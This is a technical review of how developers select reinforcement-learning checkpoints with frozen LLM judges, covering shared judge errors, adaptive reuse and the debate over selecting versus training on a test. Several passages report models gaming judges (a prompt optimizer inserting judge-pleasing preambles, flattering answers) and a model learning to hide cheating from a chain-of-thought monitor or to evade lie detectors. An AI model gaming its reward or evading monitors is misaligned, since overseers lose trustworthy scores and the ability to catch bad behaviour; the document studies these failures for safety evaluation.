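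The checklist itself was a source of shared error. Strong judges using the checklists preferred the trained policy to the initial one, even after training against the strong judge. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that strong judges without the checklists preferred the initial policy on 78.4 percent of prompts. The trained policy's answers had become more complete, which the checklists rewarded, but the judges without checklists rated them lower for factual accuracy, relevance and conciseness.

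The judges without checklists could be wrong too, for instance by undervaluing thoroughness. But a developer who gave the same checklist to a frozen judge from another company would never have learned of the disagreement. Giving the frozen judge different instructions may matter as much as choosing a different model.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a stopping signal that needs no second judge. They put the checklist in the policy's prompt, generated answers, and measured how much less likely those answers became without the checklist. A shrinking difference means the policy has learned to answer as if the checklist were always there. In all four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. It avoids a frozen judge's mistakes about whether an answer meets the criteria, but any fault in the checklist would still affect it.

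### Validation deception

A validation score can also mislead when the judge makes no mistakes, if the score covers too narrow a range of tasks. *RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "validation deception". The team trained a model to judge whether stored responses met each item on a checklist. A copy of the same model, updated at every step, acted as a checker and scored the judge's reasoning from 0 to 4, which served as the reward.

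For validation, the researchers used 100 prompts with about 250 difficult criteria whose labels people had verified. They also tested the model on four other suites that covered medical answers, pairwise preferences, summaries and professional tasks. They measured each selection rule by its regret, the gap between the run's best score on a suite and the chosen checkpoint's score, averaged over the four suites.

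| Rule (Qwen3.5-9B) | Step chosen | Suites improved over the initial model | Regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy | 180 | 2 of 4 | 5.41 |
| PAV | 130 | 4 of 4 | 1.20 |
| Last checkpoint | 200 | 2 of 4 | 5.51 |

Validation accuracy rose from 60.8 percent at the start to 73.7 percent at step 130 and 75.9 percent at step 200. But accuracy on the full checklists for the same 100 prompts rose from 92.1 percent at the start to a peak of 95.3 percent at step 130, then fell to 89.7 percent.

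PAV, or Pairwise Advantage Validity, is the researchers' alternative to accuracy alone. It combines the judge's accuracy with the accuracy of the reward:

V = (A + 2(1 − e)) / 3

A is the share of criteria on which the judge agrees with the human labels, and e is the checker's average error. To find e, the researchers multiply the share of criteria the judge got right by four, which gives the score the checker should have awarded. They then divide the average difference between this score and the checker's actual score by four, so that e lies between 0 and 1.

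Each training update compares the checker's scores for several attempts at the same item, so the difference between two scores matters more than either score. If both scores are wrong, their difference can be off by as much as the sum of the two errors, which is 2e on average.

At step 130, the checker's scores were off by an average of 1.03 on the scale from 0 to 4, so e was about 0.26 and V about 0.74. The average error later rose to 1.32, which, with the final accuracy of 75.9 percent, gives a V of about 0.70. The judge had become slightly more accurate on the validation set, but the reward had become less reliable.

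The evidence for PAV is promising but thin. The 95 percent confidence interval for V at step 130 is 0.685 to 0.797, which includes the later value, although a comparison on the same prompts would be more precise. In the other run where the researchers compared selection rules, which used a Gemma model, PAV and validation accuracy both chose step 160. The size of the regret also depends on counting a 0.01 change in a correlation as one point. The published scores for the last checkpoint suggest that more than half of its extra regret came from the summary suite, the only one of the four suites that uses a correlation.

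*RECURSE* is only analogous to frozen-judge selection, because its monitor was a human-labelled set and the model in training was itself a judge. The useful idea is to check whether the reward still agrees with human verdicts, as well as whether a validation score is rising. *RECURSE* needed only one set of labels for the whole run because the model graded the same stored responses at every checkpoint. An ordinary policy that answers questions writes new responses at every checkpoint, so people would have to grade them each time.

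### Frozen judges and newer responses

A judge with fixed weights can also become less accurate as the responses it scores change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this with olympiad-style math problems in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*. They divided models into a weaker group, which solved about a quarter of the problems on a single attempt, and a stronger group, which solved about 45 percent. The judges saw one correct and one incorrect solution from the same model and had to pick the correct one.

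The researchers trained three base models as judges, using three training methods. In all nine cases, judges trained on the weaker models' solutions were less accurate on the stronger models' solutions. At least part of this drop came from outdated training data, because judges trained on the stronger models' solutions did better on them in every case, though only slightly with one of the methods. The stronger models' mistakes may also be harder to spot. On the weaker models' solutions, the judges trained on newer solutions lost little or no accuracy compared with the judges trained on the older ones.

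None of these models had trained against the judges in the study, so the drop in accuracy didn't come from a policy learning to exploit those judges. During a reinforcement learning run, a policy may change less than models do from one generation to the next, or it may change in stranger ways. The results also cover only pairwise comparisons in mathematics, whereas a frozen judge usually scores single responses.

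An ageing judge may increasingly underrate the policy, which makes its score peak earlier, whereas a shared error delays the peak. In the running example, suppose the frozen judge credits only a fraction 1 − 0.05d of the true gain. Its score then peaks at about 12 nats instead of 20, but the chosen checkpoint still has about 97 percent of the best quality. In this invented case, ageing does much less harm than a substantial shared error.

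The obvious remedy is to retrain the frozen judge on newer responses. The developer then has to rescore the saved checkpoints with the new judge, because its scores aren't comparable with the old one's. And if the training judge learns from the same new comparisons, the two judges have another source of shared error.

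## Using the same frozen judge for many decisions

Before releasing a model, a developer may do dozens of training runs with different random seeds, learning rates, KL penalties and reward designs. The frozen judge is a convenient way to compare these runs and decide what to try next.

Suppose the judge slightly overrates answers that end with a list of next steps. Among the first few runs, the one whose answers do this most often wins by a small margin. The developer tries three learning rates with the winning recipe, and the new winner again has the most answers with this ending. Next the developer adds a bonus for practical advice to the reward and keeps it because the frozen judge's score goes up. By now almost every answer ends with a list of next steps, whether or not the user needs one. The judge's mistake has influenced the recipe at every stage, even though no gradient ever passed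 through the frozen judge.

In adaptive reuse, the developer scores new designs with the same judge, and often on the same prompts, after earlier scores have influenced those designs.

### How quickly the error can grow

Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, reviews what happens when an analyst asks k questions about the same n data points. The answer to each question is an average of numbers between 0 and 1, and the error is the largest gap between an answer and the true average. If the analyst chooses all the questions in advance, the expected error grows in proportion to

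√(log k / n).

If later questions depend on earlier answers, it can grow in proportion to

√(k / n).

Increasing the number of questions from 10 to 1,000 multiplies the first expression by 1.7 and the second by 10. A frozen judge's mean score is also an average over n prompts, so both results apply to it if the scores are scaled from 0 to 1.

In Smith's example, each data point has many yes-or-no features and a random label. The analyst asks how often each feature matches the label, then builds a classifier that takes a majority vote among the features that did better than chance. On new data, this classifier is right half the time. On the data used to build it, it appears to be right 55 percent of the time if k is a tenth of n, and 67 percent if k equals n. Only the last question depends on earlier answers, so a single adaptive step can cause this much overestimation.

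A developer can make the same mistake by testing many small changes to a reward separately and then combining those that raised the judge's score. If none of the changes really helps, each one was kept because of a lucky error, and the combined recipe benefits from all of those errors.

According to *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017), reusing one dataset for k adaptive questions gives, in the worst case, no better guarantee than splitting it into k parts and using each part once. A set of 10,000 prompts used for 100 adaptive decisions might therefore give no better guarantee than 100 new prompts per decision. But *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) proved that the number of adaptive questions can be almost exponential in the size of the dataset if analysts don't report plain averages. Later methods such as the reusable holdout and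 the Ladder use this idea.

These results show what can go wrong, but reusing a judge in an ordinary development programme may do much less harm. They also cover only sampling noise, and the judge's bias adds further error.

### Twenty checkpoints in each of thirty runs

Suppose a developer completes 30 runs, saves 20 checkpoints from each, and scores all 600 on the same 400 prompts. Assume, as before, that the checkpoints are all equally good and that the error in each mean score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation σ of 0.05.

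If the developer planned all the runs in advance and the errors are independent, the highest of the 600 scores is about 0.15 too high on average. That is only 0.06 more than the 0.09 for a single run with 20 checkpoints, even though there are thirty times as many scores.

Now suppose that each run starts from the winner of the previous one. The new checkpoints resemble that winner, so they inherit some of the lucky error in its score. Let h be the correlation between the error in a model's score and the errors of the checkpoints trained from it. The average excess in the winner's score after each run is then

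h × (previous excess) + 1.87σ√(1 − h²).

The first term is inherited luck, and the second is new luck from choosing among 20 checkpoints. The square root keeps the errors' typical size the same from run to run.

| Programme | Average excess in the final score |
|---|---|
| One run, best of 20 checkpoints | 0.09 |
| 30 runs planned in advance, best of 600 | 0.15 |
| 30 runs in a chain, h = 0.5 | 0.16 |
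| 30 runs in a chain, h = 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 30 runs in a chain, h = 0.9 | 0.39 |

*Calculated under the assumptions above, for illustration only.*

The single-run bound, σ√(2 log m), still applies if m counts every model the programme could have ended with. For the planned runs, m is 600, so the average excess is at most 0.18. In the chain, the developer picks one of 20 options 30 times, so m is 20³⁰ and the bound is σ√(2 × 30 × log 20), or 0.67. The number of runs, 30, is now outside the logarithm, so adaptive error can grow with the square root of the number of decisions.

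The value of h depends on where the error comes from. Error from randomly sampling responses disappears when the next run's checkpoints generate new ones. Error from the choice of prompts can persist, because a policy that happens to suit these 400 prompts may pass that advantage on to the next run. Error from judge bias should persist most, because it comes from habits of the policy, such as a confident tone or a favourite ending. If judge bias varies across checkpoints with a standard deviation of 0.05, the table applies to it too. The true figures could be higher, because a policy can pick up a new habit in each run without losing the old ones.

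In practice, some checkpoints really are better than others. If quality varied as much as the judge's error, and new checkpoints inherited both equally, the programme would still produce a better model, but only about half of the rise in the judge's score would be real.

### How the judge's scores get back into training

The frozen judge's choices can affect later training in several ways:

- The developer restarts training from the chosen checkpoint. The new run inherits its weights, including any habits that helped it win.
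- The chosen checkpoint generates responses for people or another model to compare, and a new training judge learns from the comparisons. If nearly all the responses share a fault, the comparisons can't teach the new judge to penalize it.
- The developer reads the frozen judge's scores and changes the reward, for example by adding a criterion or replacing the training judge.

Whether a judge was "never used in training" then becomes debatable. A good test is whether every update to the released model's weights would have been the same whatever scores the judge gave. Picking a checkpoint from a completed run passes this test, because the scores determine only how many of the updates the developer keeps. Picking among several completed runs also passes if the developer planned them all in advance.

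The claim stops being true at the first update after the developer restarts from a chosen checkpoint, or at the first update that uses data or a reward that the scores influenced. It also stops being true if the developer uses the judge to find the best learning rate and then trains the final model with that rate. In all these cases, the developer can still truthfully say that the judge's scores never entered the reward, but this is a much weaker claim.

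### How developers chose models from 2022 to 2024

Judges became popular for choosing models partly because validation loss, the obvious alternative, works badly. Validation loss measures how well a model predicts held-out example answers, and it often starts to rise while the model's own answers are still improving. In the supervised runs that Chang and colleagues studied, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss gave 0.76 points lower accuracy than keeping the last one. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) found that validation loss was lowest in the first epoch in 10 of 11 runs, although the checkpoint that solved the most tasks always came from epoch 3 or later.

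*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that InstructGPT's validation loss got worse after one epoch of supervised training, but that further training improved both the reward model's score and human ratings. OpenAI therefore chose its final supervised models by reward-model score, after trying up to seven learning rates and different numbers of epochs.

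The team also used a reward model to choose checkpoints for two competing models and to settle a contest between two researchers over the best prompt for GPT-3. A reward model of the same size, 6 billion weights, supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. However, human labellers, rather than the reward model, made the main comparisons between the finished models. Reinforcement learning also started from separately trained models, whose learning rates the team chose by loss, rather than from the supervised models that the reward model had selected.

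Meta developed its chat model in five successive versions, according to *Llama 2* (2023). For each version, it compared several candidates using scores from its latest reward models, and it later checked the major versions with human raters. The reward models also supplied the training reward, and they were not frozen, because Meta kept training better ones as new human comparisons arrived.

The team was aware of Goodhart's law and added a more general reward model, trained on public data, as a check. It saw no sign that its reward models' scores were diverging from human preferences, and suggested that the regular updates might be helping. It also thought its reward models might be biased towards Llama, so it had GPT-4 compare the responses with ChatGPT's. The latest Llama model still won more than 60 percent of GPT-4's comparisons, but by a smaller margin than with Meta's reward models.

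Llama 2 also shows how choices feed back into training. The new model and the previous one both wrote responses for the next round of human comparisons. The best available reward model also picked the best of several responses to each prompt, and the next version trained on those. Early versions learned only from the previous version's responses. The models improved steadily overall, but the team found by examining the third version's output that it had become worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data largely fixed such problems.

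*Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement* (2023) combined a judge with human inspection. The researchers grouped checkpoints by KL distance, kept the one or two in each group with the highest reward on validation data, and read 10 to 20 responses before making the final choice. Grouping prevents the checkpoints furthest from the initial policy from filling the shortlist. Reading so few responses catches only common faults. A problem that affects one response in ten has a 35 percent chance of not appearing in 10 responses, and a 12 percent chance of not appearing in 20.

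In *Instruct-SkillMix*, Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024) also found that validation loss didn't identify the best checkpoint, so they chose among supervised checkpoints by performance on 100 held-out questions. A Llama model chosen this way reached a win rate of 42.8 percent, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark in which a language model compares answers with a fixed reference. The benchmark uses different questions, so a lucky choice on the original 100 wouldn't inflate the result, but any other bias common to both sets of scores still could.

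### Recent reports

Papers from 2026 describe choosing checkpoints with a mixture of judges, fixed rules and personal judgement. *PragReST* (2026) used reinforcement learning to help models understand implied meanings. The researchers saved a checkpoint after every update and kept the one that scored highest on new questions, as scored by the same judge that had supplied the training reward. This fixed rule meant they didn't have to pick a checkpoint by hand, which was their aim. Without a second judge, however, the rule can detect overfitting to the training questions but not overoptimization.

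Selection rules fixed in advance can also fail. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil language model whose developers wrote their selection rule before the pilot runs. The rule covered translation, tool use, chat quality, and tests of how the model describes itself and responds to a crisis. No checkpoint qualified until the developers waived one test of the model's identity, and the rule then selected step 700. A manual assessment of that checkpoint was mixed, but the first author chose it for release. The paper lists five departures from the written plans and warns that the development results are not independent tests.

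*Paritok-4B* (2026) describes a model that shortens the material a coding agent has to read. The checkpoint from step 2,200 scored slightly better overall than the one from step 2,000 on 100 test segments, but the developers released step 2,000 after also trying the best candidates on real traffic. They acknowledge that a reader with only the published scores would choose step 2,200.

Other decisions are barely documented. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the researchers tried different KL penalties, response lengths and checkpoints before fixing the settings for their main comparison. They reasonably left these trials out of the results because the trials didn't isolate the effect of the judge. However, they don't say which score guided the trials, so a reader can't tell how much adaptive reuse came before the published comparison.

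None of these projects involves a large company's flagship model, so they are weak evidence about how the biggest developers choose.

### A prompt optimizer that learned its judge's vocabulary

Repeated selection can exploit a judge even when nobody trains any weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on systems in which one language model, the optimizer, repeatedly rewrites the instructions for another. After each change, the system measures the pass rate on a set of cases and keeps the change only if it hasn't lowered the rate. Most of the work involved reviewing contracts.

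On some tasks, a judge checked whether the reviewing model's explanation of a problem matched a human reviewer's. The optimizer changed the instructions so that every explanation began with a stock preamble full of terms the judge rewarded. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the reviewing model was no more precise at identifying defects.

In Wahi's design, the optimizer received more than scores. Another model read the failed cases and their verdicts, then gave the optimizer a diagnosis. The result therefore doesn't prove that accepting or rejecting changes by score would have been enough to find the trick. It is closer to a developer reading a frozen judge's reasons for low scores and editing the reward in response. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The suites scored this way had at most 19 cases, and no single number of cases up to 19 gives both percentages,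 so the two figures probably cover different sets of cases.

On the largest suite, Wahi hid 19 of the 100 cases from the optimizer. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the other 81 cases and by 10.5 points on the hidden ones, which Wahi considers good evidence of real generalization. But 10.5 points is only two of the 19 hidden cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could move the result by one case. A language model judged both groups, so wording that exploited the judge could have raised both pass rates.

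Tuning the judge itself caused similar problems. Wahi's team wanted a judge whose 1-to-5 ratings of software would match those of human engineers. In an early prototype, the optimizer replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's output no longer had the expected format, so the system silently recorded a 3 for everything. These default ratings differed from the human ones by 0.92 points on average, compared with 0.96 for the real judge's ratings. The system therefore selected the placeholder as the best guide, and only a human check caught the mistake.

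A later version of the judge exactly matched the human rating for 80 percent of the 15 code directories used to tune it, but it agreed with the labels for only 51.9 percent of the full suite of 54. If the 15 were part of the 54, as Wahi's description suggests, the judge matched 12 of the 15 and 16 of the other 39, or 41 percent. Some of this drop may come from the labels, because engineers rated only 15 directories and a model calibrated to their ratings labelled the rest. The paper also gives the size of the tuning set as 10 in one place.

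Wahi compared six versions of this judge's prompt on the full suite and concluded that only the last one helped, by making the judge write its reasoning before its score. With that version, the judge matched 28 of the 54 ratings, compared with 25 for the original prompt. The change may well be an improvement, but some of the gain could be luck, because the margin is only three ratings and there were six versions to choose from.

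## Whether selecting on a judge is as harmful as training on it

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarizes a March 2025 post in which Matt MacDermott argued against treating selection as a slow, gentle form of training, even though repeated selection can exploit a judge. He was writing about detectors of misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals its developers didn't intend, but the argument applies to any test of a model, including a frozen judge.

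Suppose a lab has a list of training ideas, and only 10 percent of them would produce an aligned model. The lab also has a test that 90 percent of aligned models pass and 90 percent of misaligned models fail. It could use the test in two ways:

- **Selection:** pick an idea at random, train a model, and run the test at the end. If the model fails, discard it and try another idea, until one passes.
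- **Training:** add a penalty for failing the test to the training objective.

Of every 100 models the lab might produce, 10 are aligned, and 9 of those pass. Nine of the 90 misaligned models also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50 percent chance of being aligned.

With the penalty, MacDermott expects the chance to stay at about 10 percent. He assumes that the test is easy to fool, so that for every misaligned model that fails, there is another with almost the same weights that is just as misaligned but passes. Training will probably find the one that passes. He acknowledges that this is a guess about how training behaves, whereas the 50 percent follows from the assumptions.

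Selection helps little when few models are aligned and the test is weak. MacDermott calculates that if 1 percent of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 2 percent chance of being aligned. Passing five tests of that quality would raise the chance to 24 percent, but only if the tests' mistakes were unrelated.

The calculation depends on the lab producing its candidates without regard to the test, accepting the first one that passes a fixed threshold, and learning nothing from the failures. Checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run meet these conditions only partly.

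### How the training judge affects the candidates

Only the training judge helps produce the checkpoints, but if the two judges share errors, as in the runs by Liu and colleagues, training makes bad checkpoints more likely to pass the frozen judge. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* therefore argues that whether a developer has trained on a test is a matter of degree, which depends on how closely the test's failures correlate with those of the tests used in training.

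The table shows how this affects MacDermott's example. Good models still pass 90 percent of the time, and 10 percent of candidates are good.

| Bad candidates that pass | Chance that a passing candidate is good |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% |

*Calculated from Bayes' rule, for illustration only.*

In the last row, selection achieves no more than MacDermott expects from training on the test.

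His example also assumes that each candidate independently has a 10 percent chance of being good. Checkpoints from one run share a starting model, reward and prompts, so they tend to be good or bad together. In the extreme case, a run has a 10 percent chance of producing only good checkpoints and otherwise produces only bad ones. If the test's errors are still independent, a developer who keeps testing checkpoints will eventually find one that passes in either kind of run, so that checkpoint has only a 10 percent chance of being good.

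The number of failures before a checkpoint passes is informative, though. A checkpoint that passes on the first attempt has a 50 percent chance of being good. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is 10 percent, and if two fail before the third passes, it is about 1 percent. Real runs lie between the extremes, because early and late checkpoints can differ a lot. But a developer who has rejected most of a run should be suspicious of the checkpoint that passes.

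### Accepting the first pass or taking the highest score

The peak rule picks the candidate with the highest score, which can be riskier than accepting the first one above a threshold. Suppose that 10 percent of candidates are good and score 8, 89 percent are bad and score 5, and the other 1 percent are bad but have learned a trick that earns them a 9. A developer who accepts the first candidate to reach 7 gets a good one 91 percent of the time. Taking the highest of 20 independent candidates gives a good one 72 percent of the time, and taking the highest of 100 gives a good one 37 percent of the time. This is because a candidate with the trick outscores every good one, and a larger pool is more likely to contain such a candidate.

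In a single run, the difference depends on how biased the judge is. The table uses the running example, with a frozen judge whose bias grows in proportion to d. It assumes closely spaced checkpoints and compares the quality of the first to reach a score of 1.5 with that of the highest-scoring one.

| Bias per unit of d | Quality when the score first reaches 1.5 | Quality at the frozen-judge peak |
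|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.79 |
| 0.1 | 1.33 | 1.73 |
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| 0.4 | 1.06 | 0.00 |

*Invented biases, for illustration only.*

The threshold stops training early, before the bias has had much time to grow. This loses some quality when the bias is small but prevents a severe failure when it is large.

The threshold is hard to choose. If the developer in this example had required a score of 2.0 from the unbiased judge, no checkpoint would have passed. Lowering the threshold until one passes amounts to choosing the checkpoint with the highest score.

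Published methods are often closer to picking the maximum score than to applying MacDermott's threshold. *Compositional RL* (2026), which trains models to reason together, scored the policy every 3 steps on 16 held-out questions, with one attempt at each. It stopped training after 25 evaluations without improvement and reported results for the highest-scoring checkpoint. If 25 checkpoints each had an even chance on every question, with independent errors, each would average 8 right answers, but the best score would typically be about 12. The reported results came from a separate test set, so this luck didn't inflate them, but it may have strongly influenced which checkpoint was selected.

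*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) goes further and takes the maximum score over training settings as well as checkpoints. For its chat models, the score came from ArmoRM, the reward model that also supplied the training reward. The researchers then chose more carefully among the best checkpoints for different versions of the training data. They shortlisted those whose reward was statistically close to the highest, then kept those that were also close to the highest on a length-corrected reward. If several remained, they took the one with the highest original reward. This reduces the influence of small differences in score and makes a checkpoint less likely to win only because of the length of its responses.

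*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between updating a policy and updating its reward model, and uses a preset threshold to decide when to stop. The researchers continued only while the updated policy won at least 60 percent of validation comparisons. In a four-round test, this rule stopped the process in the fourth round and kept the model from the third. However, they set the threshold after seeing a win rate of 63.5 percent in the first round. Each policy also started from the previous one, so the policies were not independent candidates of the kind MacDermott describes.

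### Learning from the failures

All the checkpoints from a completed run exist before the developer chooses one, so the developer can't use the failures to improve the candidates. This changes when the frozen judge's scores influence the next run, which is the adaptive reuse described earlier.

MacDermott concedes that in real validation, unlike in his model, people use earlier scores to decide what to try next and usually want the highest score they can get. He still thinks that validation involves a lot of trying things until something works, and that overfitting to a validation set is a much smaller problem in practice than overfitting to training data.

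But a developer who ignores failures also wastes information. A published reply to MacDermott argues that a lab with a good test and plenty of attempts should use them to find out which training ideas are bad. Suppose the lab trains ten models with each of two ideas. If nine pass with one idea and only one passes with the other, the lab learns far more than it would from a single pass. However, the nine that passed may all have learned the same trick, in which case they are hardly better evidence than one pass.

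### When training on the test wins

The reply's main objection concerns the comparison itself. Training on a test may make it less informative, but it may also produce more good models. To see which effect is larger, we can write Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

odds(good | pass) = [P(pass | good) / P(pass | bad)] × odds(good)

A 10 percent chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The ratio in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a good model is to pass than a bad one. Training can change both the likelihood ratio and the odds on the right, so neither alone is enough to tell which approach is better.

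The table gives one case where selection alone is better and one where training is better. When the lab trains on the test, it still runs the test at the end and discards any model that fails.

| Approach | Good models before the test | Good models that pass | Bad models that pass | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a passing model is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 10% | 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% |
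| Training, mostly teaches tricks | 20% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |
| Training, mostly improves the model | 60% | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 69% |

*Invented figures, for illustration only.*

In the second row, training doubles the share of good models but makes the test useless, so selection alone would have been better. In the third, the test loses most of its power, but the lab still does better than with selection alone because many more of its models are good. Training is better than selection alone whenever it multiplies the odds of a good model by more than it divides the likelihood ratio. If training makes the test useless, it has to raise the share of good models above 50 percent to beat selection alone in this example.

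Training on the test also takes fewer attempts. With selection alone, 18 percent of models pass, so the lab has to train between five and six on average to get one that passes. In the third row, 78 percent pass, so the lab has to train 1.3 on average. A lab that can afford only one large run may have to accept the resulting model whether or not it passes, and would then care most about the share of models that are good before the test is applied.

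Selecting on a test can even leave a lab worse off than taking the first model it trains. Suppose the test rewards a model for admitting few mistakes. An honest model with minor faults admits them and fails, while a dishonest one admits nothing and passes. Dishonest models are then more likely to pass than honest ones, so the likelihood ratio is below 1.

### Evidence on training against detectors

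For judges of response quality, MacDermott's pessimism about training is wrong at the start of a run, as the early gains in Gao and colleagues' gold-standard experiments show. A policy that starts far from the best response can often raise its score most easily by improving its responses. Tricking the judge becomes easier once the obvious improvements have run out.

For detectors of bad behaviour, *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* collects results on both sides. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In an experiment on programming tasks, OpenAI penalized a model during training when a monitor found signs of cheating in this reasoning. The model learned to cheat without mentioning it. However, the monitor couldn't see the model's actions, which may have made it easier for the model to hide its intention than to stop cheating.

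Another experiment, by the research organization FAR, used detectors that look for lies in a model's internal activity. When the detector caught fewer than about 70 percent of lies, the model learned to evade it and lied more than 85 percent of the time. The model lied less than 25 percent of the time when the detector caught more than about 80 percent, when the KL penalty was strong, or when the model trained on stored responses instead of its own new ones.

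These results support the reply to MacDermott, since training against a detector produced honesty in some conditions and evasion in others. They do not show that such training is safe in general, because a lab has to know that its detector is good enough, and it no longer has an untouched detector to check with. A language model added the details of the set-ups to the post, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact thresholds.

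### Stopping on a separate criterion

An earlier version of this dispute, specifically about early stopping, took place in a 2022 discussion of shard theory, a theory of how training shapes an AI system's values. LawrenceC, who had written a summary of the theory, argued that a developer who stops training when a second proxy is high is in effect selecting for the sum of the two proxies.

Alex Turner, one of the theory's founders, disagreed in a comment as TurnTrout. He wrote that using a criterion that supplies no gradients to decide when to stop training was "not at all similar" to reinforcement learning on a joint objective. He later softened this to "seems in many ways extremely dissimilar". The stopping criterion doesn't reinforce anything, so it can't teach the policy new behaviour.

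Turner is right about the mechanism. Training on the training judge's score produces a series of checkpoints, and the frozen judge's score only determines which one to stop at. Training on the sum of the two scores changes the checkpoints themselves. Suppose the frozen judge overrates flattery and the training judge's score doesn't depend on it. If 5 percent of the initial policy's answers contain flattery, the figure will probably drift a little during training, and the checkpoint that the frozen judge scores highest out of 20 might have 6 percent. Adding the frozen judge's score to the reward would push the figure towards 100 percent.

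LawrenceC is still right that the final model depends on both proxies. Among the checkpoints on the training path, the developer does prefer those that the second judge overrates, but this has a large effect only when training already produces such checkpoints.

### An experiment with two imperfect judges

A reader posting as aog replied to Turner by proposing an experiment. A gold-standard judge, as in the work by Gao and colleagues, would label a limited number of comparisons. The researchers would train two reward models on different samples of these comparisons, then use one to train the policy and the other to decide when to stop. They would score the resulting policy with the gold-standard judge. In a variation, they would train the stopping judge on altered, adversarial or especially difficult examples, so that its mistakes differed more from the training judge's.

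Only parts of this experiment seem to have been published. The split-half experiments by Bai and colleagues had no gold-standard judge, and the experiments by Gao and colleagues had no second imperfect judge whose score could determine when to stop training.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion weights against judges with 4 billion. A separate gold-standard judge rated checkpoints saved throughout training. The curves show early gains and late reversals, which a summary of the best checkpoints would hide. But each curve is a single run, so some of the reversals may not recur with another random seed. To measure how much of the early gain a developer could keep, the researchers would need to let another imperfect judge choose the checkpoint.

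The result isn't obvious in advance, because comparisons used for the stopping judge can't also be used for the training judge. In the reinforcement learning formula, a better training judge has a lower β. Suppose that α is 1 and that β is 0.4 when the training judge gets half of the comparisons and 0.35 when it gets all of them. With half, a perfect stopping judge would end the run at the peak, where quality is 1.79. With all of them, the peak is higher, at 2.24, but the developer has no stopping judge and has to guess where the peak is. It is at 41 nats, and stopping anywhere between about 8 and 118 nats would give a better policy than dividing the comparisons.

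These figures are invented, and a smaller difference in β would favour the stopping judge. But they show that a fair experiment should compare at least three uses of the same data: training one better judge and stopping at a fixed KL distance, keeping half the data for a stopping judge, and averaging two judges' scores in the reward. The last would directly test the disagreement between Turner and LawrenceC.

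### Four bits of selection

Turner also compared selection and training by how much information each uses. He considered a choice among 12 runs with different random seeds, which can convey at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. The limit for one choice among 20 checkpoints is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. With 400 prompts per checkpoint, the frozen judge produces 8,000 scores, but they only determine which checkpoint is released.

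Training gets far more information from the judge's scores than selection does. The run by Bhattarai and colleagues had 2,048 scored answers in every step. If each score could take ten values, it could convey up to 3.3 bits, or about 6,800 bits per step. This is a generous upper limit, because many scores are predictable from others and some of the variation is noise, but a run has hundreds of steps. Training also links each score to a particular response, so it can reinforce one trick without changing the rest of the policy's behaviour, whereas a developer who chooses a checkpoint has to accept all of its behaviour.

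The small number of bits limits the harm selection can do. A chosen checkpoint can have a fault only if at least one candidate has it, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the candidates' separate chances. Choosing among 20 checkpoints can therefore make a fault at most 20 times as likely as it is in the average candidate. If a serious exploit of the frozen judge appears in one checkpoint in a million, selection can raise the risk to at most one in 50,000. Training on the frozen judge has no such limit, because it can produce behaviour that was practically absent from the initial policy.

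The limit is useless when the fault is common. If one checkpoint in ten has it, 20 independent checkpoints will include at least one with the fault 88 percent of the time, and a judge that scores the fault highly will pick it. Repeated choices also weaken the limit quickly. Thirty successive choices among 20 options convey up to 130 bits, which is little compared with one step of training, but they could make a fault up to 20³⁰ times as likely, so the limit rules out almost nothing.

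In the flattery example, 4.3 bits of selection did little damage because all the checkpoints flattered users about equally often. Suppose instead that the training judge also rewards flattery, so the share of flattering answers rises from 5 percent to 90 percent during the run. A frozen judge that gives flattery higher scores can then lead the developer to pick the 90 percent checkpoint in a single choice, because training has already done all the optimization needed to produce it.

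## Ways to keep selection and measurement apart

A developer who chooses a checkpoint by the frozen judge's score must account for sampling noise, judge bias and the effects of reusing the judge. Most safeguards deal with noise or reuse, and few do much about bias.

### A separate judge for each job

The simplest precaution is to use three judges. The training judge supplies the reward, the frozen judge's scores determine which checkpoint is selected, and a reporting judge scores that checkpoint once, on new prompts.

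The new prompts and the new judge solve different problems. New prompts remove the luck in the winning score, which is why the gain Chang and colleagues measured almost vanished on questions they hadn't used for selection. New prompts don't remove the judge's bias, B, because the same judge will overrate the same habits on any prompts.

A reporting judge replaces B with its own bias. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and each judge's bias varies across them with a standard deviation of 0.05. As before, the frozen judge's bias for the winner is about 0.09 above its average. If the two judges' biases have correlation r, the reporting judge's bias for that checkpoint is about 0.09r above its own average. The selection effect therefore disappears if the biases are uncorrelated, halves at a correlation of 0.5, and remains in full at a correlation of 1. Even an uncorrelated judge may score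 every checkpoint too high, and that error stays in the reported figure.

A developer can test whether two judges make different errors by having people grade a few hundred responses from late checkpoints, subtracting those grades from each judge's scores, and checking whether the resulting errors are correlated. Comparing the raw scores isn't enough, because any two competent judges will agree on most responses.

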